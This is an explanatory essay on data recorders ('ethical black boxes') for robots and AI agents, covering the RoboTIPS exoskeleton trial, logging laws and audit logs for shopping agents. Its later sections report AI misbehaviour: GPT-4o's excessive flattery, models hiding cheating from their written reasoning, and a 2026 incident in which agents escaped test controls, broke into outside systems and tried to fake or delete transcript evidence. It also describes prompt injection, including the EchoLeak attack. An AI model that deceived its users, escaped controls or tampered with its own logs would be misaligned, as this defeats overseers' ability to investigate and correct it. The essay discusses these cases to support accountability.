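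The recorder was supposed to save 12 values every second: four muscle readings, two signals that activate the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The exoskeleton sent the data by Bluetooth to a laptop. Because of a fault on the day, the recorder did not capture the muscle sensor data.

Two investigators examined the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed the people involved and then read the log. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in this. Even that data might not have settled the matter. A shove can take less than a second and could fall between two readings. Paul could also have pushed Mike with his body weight while keeping his elbows bent at the same angle.

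The investigators were highly confident in their explanation of the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had indeed disconnected the power as part of the scenario, choosing a moment when Paul was not moving a box so that he would not get hurt.

This finding changed who looked responsible. The manager had blamed the accident on Paul's state of mind. In their 2020 framework, Winfield and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that was not entirely in their control. Paul had broken safety rules by working alone, but the log helped to establish that the power failure was not his fault.

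However, the zeros alone would not have been enough to establish a power loss. Winfield and colleagues first call them "clear and unambiguous evidence" of one, but later say that all-zero records could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. The second statement is correct, because a broken recorder or a lost Bluetooth connection might produce the same readings, and the investigators already knew that part of the recording had failed that day. Their conclusion was still sound because other evidence supported it. Paul said that the device stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was stiff, which a recorder fault would not have caused.

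After the trial, Winfield and colleagues recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat continued while the other readings fell to zero, investigators would know that the robot still had power. If the heartbeat stopped too, they would not know whether the robot had lost power. A recorder with its own battery could remove most of this uncertainty by logging its own condition and the voltage of the robot's power supply.

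The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, a rule that workers must stop when a manager tells them to, a fail-safe so that a power cut cannot freeze the exoskeleton under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. The unplanned fault prompted the alarm recommendation, but the sensors may have been working, since Winfield and colleagues say only that the recorder did not capture the muscle data.

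The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to interpret, and neither was an expert on exoskeletons. They asked for a tool that could plot or replay the log, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so they could ask more specific questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. One solution would be to let witnesses give an uninterrupted account first, then read the log, then interview them again.

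Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role. The trial makes this plausible for the power failure, but the published accounts of this trial and the others do not describe a second team investigating the same accident without the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, also co-wrote the 2020 framework, so the trial does not show how well an outsider would do with the method. The investigators finished their interviews before they opened the log, so they could have made a rough comparison with almost no extra work by writing down their conclusions and their confidence at that point and again afterwards.

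### Humanlike robots and psychological harm

Witnesses may describe a robot differently from other machines. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, an August 2024 conference paper by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, reports that investigators interviewed for RoboTIPS noticed people describing robots in human terms, for instance as shy. A pilot would be unlikely to call a flight control system "a bit aggressive". Such descriptions are vague about what the machine did, but investigators should not discard them, because a belief about what the robot wanted may explain what the witness did next. If a robot is very lifelike, a witness might not be sure whether they saw a person or a machine. In one experiment the paper cites, people who saw an android for about two seconds could not tell that it was not human.

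Salvini and colleagues also consider robots that can describe an accident in words. They warn that judges may trust such an account too readily, because people tend to assume that machines are more accurate than human witnesses. A defendant who wants to challenge the robot's account may also need an expert they cannot afford. They therefore recommend that investigators always be able to extract the raw data from the recorder.

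In June 2023, RoboTIPS tested a scenario involving psychological harm, which is harder to investigate than a collision. In the scenario, a young girl's attachment to her robotic dog turns into an addiction and a source of stress. A software virus that changes the dog's behaviour is one of several causes. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used testimony and the log to find out why the robot had misbehaved.

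A log might show when the virus changed the dog's behaviour, how long the girl played with it and what it said to her. The log would not show how she felt, or whether she would have become distressed without the virus. Investigators would need to talk to her and her parents, and probably to a psychologist. They might also need months of data, because attachment develops slowly, but the draft standard's suggested settings would fill a memory card in days.

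A robot can also upset a child without any malfunction that its sensors could detect. Cambridge researchers observed children under five with toys that use generative AI. In one case described in CHIA's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*, a child told the toy "I love you", and the toy answered with a reminder to follow its guidelines. A recorder that stored speech would preserve the exchange, but someone would still have to judge whether it had hurt the child. Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka addressed such harm in *On the Investigation of Psychological Accidents Involving Social Robots Using Data Recorders*, presented in Paris in February 2025.

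### Who would investigate a real accident

RoboTIPS chose its own investigators and had full access to the logs. After a real accident, the manufacturer might refuse to hand over the data. Salvini and colleagues cite two US criminal cases. Apple declined to unlock the iPhone of one of the killers in the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and the FBI got in with another company's help. In 2017 Amazon resisted giving police the data from a murder suspect's Echo smart speaker. If companies can resist the police, a care home or a family is unlikely to have more success.

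Some evidence suggests that the public expects machines to keep such records. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about a scenario in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly with no witnesses. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not recall the details of a collision, 12% did not, and 15% were unsure.

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues suggested reporting an accident like Rose's to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. They doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot accident, and urged both to create specialist branches. They knew of only one investigation agency that had handled automated vehicle accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, which had investigated five.

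Britain has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles authorised to drive themselves on roads. The Act gives the inspectors legal powers to obtain evidence. As in aviation, their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. In 2025 the government expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The inspectors' remit does not cover care robots, toys or exoskeletons, and no body appears to have equivalent powers for those machines. Rose's family would still depend on the manufacturer's cooperation and on regulators that have no specialist robot branch.

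## Extending the idea from robots to AI software, 2017 to 2026

The 2017 proposal covered "robots and autonomous systems". Winfield and Jirotka later extended it to other AI, but only in passing. In a 2019 post, Winfield wrote that "all robots (and some AIs)" should have the recorder, and in 2021, on Robohub, he dropped "some". Jirotka used the 2019 wording in *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post for bidt, a Bavarian research institute. Neither the 2019 post nor Jirotka's explains which AI systems need a recorder, or what it should store for a program that has no motors. The 2022 draft standard covered only social robots, so other people have done most of the work on software.

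Siddharth Peter de Souza, a doctoral student in law at Humboldt University in Berlin, suggested an ethical black box for legal AI, such as programs that research case law or review documents. According to an undated Legal Futures news report, *Call for legal AI to have “ethical black box” to explain decisions*, he wanted it to "establish a process for discovering how and why a robot acted". This wording is so close to "the process of discovering why and how a robot caused an accident", in the abstract of *The case for an ethical black box*, that de Souza had probably read it, although Legal Futures does not name Winfield and Jirotka.

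De Souza was worried about hidden prejudice, and gave the example of a program used by US judges that overestimated how likely black defendants were to reoffend. A recorder is less useful for finding this kind of bias than for investigating an accident. The record for one defendant would show the input data and the resulting score, and both might look reasonable. To find the bias, researchers have to compare many scores with what the defendants did afterwards. Logs could supply the scores, but only if researchers had access to thousands of them.

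The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* has a clearer link to the proposal, because it recommends an ethical black box for AI systems in general and names RoboTIPS. Its version would record sensor data, internal status, decisions, the behaviour of the system and its operator, and the effects, all with the time and location.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites aircraft recorders as a precedent for an audit trail that could also cover a system's design and training. This would help when a problem's cause predates the system's use. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A log of conversations would show the flattery, but investigators would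 need a record of the changes to explain it.

Recent proposals focus on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Two papers from September 2026 take their names from aviation. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a prototype for *Agent Flight Recorder*, and Brömme (2026) described an architecture in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. Both papers discuss earlier work on tamper-evident logs and blockchains, but not the ethical black box. Their comparison with aviation may be independent of that proposal, since the flight recorder is an obvious model.

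### Laws and standards on logging

Several laws and standards resemble the proposal, but no published document appears to show that Winfield and Jirotka influenced them. The European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 16, 2017 called for advanced robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction they carry out, including the logic behind their decisions. The resolution was not binding and did not specify how long to keep the data or who could read them. It came five months before the Surrey conference, so the published paper cannot have prompted it.

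UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed within a motorway lane. Cars with such a system must record when it switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason. New entries overwrite the oldest once the memory is full. Access to the data depends on national law.

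Such a record would show whether the driver or the system was in control. Investigators of the 2016 Tesla crash had to establish this from data in the company's own format. However, the required entries do not include camera images or the objects the software detected, so they would not explain why a car failed to brake for the side of a trailer.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies to many more kinds of AI. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and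 the people who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 21, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a competent authority access to those logs on reasoned request, but does not give an injured user the same access.

These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending regulation set the starting date at December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

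The amendment also affects robots, many of which are legally machinery. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 12 does not apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the Act's high-risk requirements, including the logging rule, into machinery law. Until it does, the makers of those robots will not know exactly what they must record.

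The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 could supply some of the missing detail. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet finished, and linked it to Article 12. The public summary does not specify which fields to record, how long to keep them or who may read them.

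### An agent that buys the wrong ink

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to reorder the printer ink she bought last time, for no more than £40. The agent spends £180 on cartridges that do not fit her printer. The AI Act's logging duty would probably not cover this agent, because shopping is not a high-risk use. If the developer kept a log anyway, its contents would correspond to a robot's roughly as follows:

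| Robot | Agent | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Prompts and retrieved data | The user's request, the developer's standing instructions, her order history and the shop's web pages |
| Robot type and software version | Model version and settings | The exact model that handled the order |
| High-level decision | The tool call that the model proposes | Buy these cartridges |
| Reason | The model's written reasoning | "These match the last order" |
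| Actuator output | The tool call that runs | The item, quantity and price sent to the shop |
| Effect | The result | An order confirmation and a card payment |

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the model's proposed action separately from the action carried out, much as a robot's log can hold both a joint's target position and the position it reached. If the model's proposed action was to order one pack and the shop received an order for four, the fault probably lies in the software between the model and the shop.

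The log would also show whether the £40 limit reached the model, whether any automatic check compared the price with that limit, and whether the user approved the order. It would show whether the shop's page contained a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker writes to take control of an agent. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after use, and give the contents of a shopping cart as an example. That record could show whether the wrong cartridges were already in the cart from an earlier visit.

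*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what reports of security incidents should contain. The list includes the identity behind each tool call, because an agent may act with its user's permissions or with its own. It also distinguishes the independence that designers intended from the independence the agent had at the time. The designers of the shopping agent might have meant the user to approve every order, but the log could record that she had turned approvals off.

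The log cannot show which printer the user had in mind if she owns two. If she approved the order, the log may not show whether she read the price. It also does not determine who should pay for the ink. If the model had the right printer number and the price limit but used neither, the inputs and actions alone would not explain why.

### What changes without a body

A software agent leaves no bruises or damaged parts to check the log against. In the exoskeleton trial, investigators could compare the zeros in the log with the paramedic's account of a stiff arm. When an agent makes a purchase, the best independent evidence is likely to be the shop's and bank's records, which would confirm the order and the payment but not what the agent read beforehand.

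In other ways, software is easier to investigate. An agent's recorder can copy every word the model receives, whereas a robot's recorder samples its surroundings and can miss a shove between two readings. Investigators can also rerun the incident with the same model version, settings and inputs. They could delete a suspicious sentence from the shop's page and see whether the agent still buys the wrong ink. This experiment would apply the counterfactual test from why-because analysis. They would have to run it many times, because a model may respond differently to identical inputs. They would also need saved copies of the pages and access to the model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

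Outsiders often lack the records needed to explain an AI incident. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public advisories described what happened but not how the instructions got past Copilot's defences, or whether the model failed to recognise them as malicious. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the records of the fix.

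The data may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and some customers could arrange for no storage. They suggest keeping logs longer when agents handle riskier tasks, such as online purchases. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the AI Act's six-month retention period may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Longer storage makes the privacy problem worse, because an agent's log may contain emails, medical questions and bank details.

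An agent may also be able to interfere with its own log. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. They also found attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts. The robot standard's rule that data should flow only into the recorder is therefore even more important for agents. The recorder should run on a system that the agent cannot control.

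The Agent Flight Recorder also addresses a weakness of the robot standard's checksum, which anyone can recalculate after changing a record. It links the records with hashes, groups them into batches, and publishes a short code for each batch on a blockchain. In tests on a log of 10,000 events, the links alone exposed edits at nine of ten positions. They missed changes to the last event, which in a real case might be the accident itself. Batching exposed those changes too, and the published codes exposed attempts to substitute a different version of the log. The estimated publishing cost was $2.30 per 100,000 events.

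None of this guarantees a complete log. If the agent acts through a route the recorder does not monitor, the log will omit that action. Brömme adds that a compromised system could hide the real message and record a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check.

Access to the record matters as much as its security. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a visible record can become a substitute for responsibility if nobody can question the organisation behind it. It recommends that companies publish who may challenge an agent's action, what evidence they need and who will review the case. Jirotka similarly argues in the bidt post that a robot's recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation. For the user with the wrong ink, a sensible minimum would be a readable copy of the order's log and someone at the company who can correct the mistake.

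### Recorded reasons and real causes

Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record it, including plans the agent rejected. Pustozerova and colleagues agree, partly because the reasoning may reveal an attack. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

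The main objection is that a recorded reason may not be the real cause of what a neural network did. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicted that a log of a robot's ethical governor would show "exactly why" it made a wrong decision, which is plausible when the robot follows explicit rules. A language model's written reasoning, however, is text that the network generates, not a readout of the calculations inside it. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the reasoning behind a model's actions, and cite evidence that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide the cheating.

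A false reason could mislead an investigation. Suppose the shopping agent wrote that it chose the cartridges because they matched the last order, when a hidden instruction on the shop's page had determined its choice. An investigator who trusted the explanation might repair the order history tool and leave the agent open to the same attack. A model may also act without writing out its reasoning, which leaves no explanation to record. These problems may make it hard for systems built on these models to meaningfully meet Level 4 of IEEE 7001, which requires a log of the reasons for decisions.

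A log of inputs and actions is useful even if it doesn't record reasons. A flight data recorder does not store the pilots' thoughts, and the Tesla's data helped investigators even though they had to study the braking system separately. In the ink case, investigators could recommend better filtering if the page contained a hidden instruction, or a price check if there was none, without relying on the model's written reason for its choice. They can also treat that reason as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the purchase.

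Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how easily such a log could answer specific questions. They planted failures in simulated agent logs and searched for the safety check involved. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of their structured fields returned only the relevant record. However, they wrote the searches knowing which failures they had planted, and no independent investigators took part. The result suggests that a standard format saves time when investigators already know what to look for, but working that out may be the hardest part of investigating a real incident.
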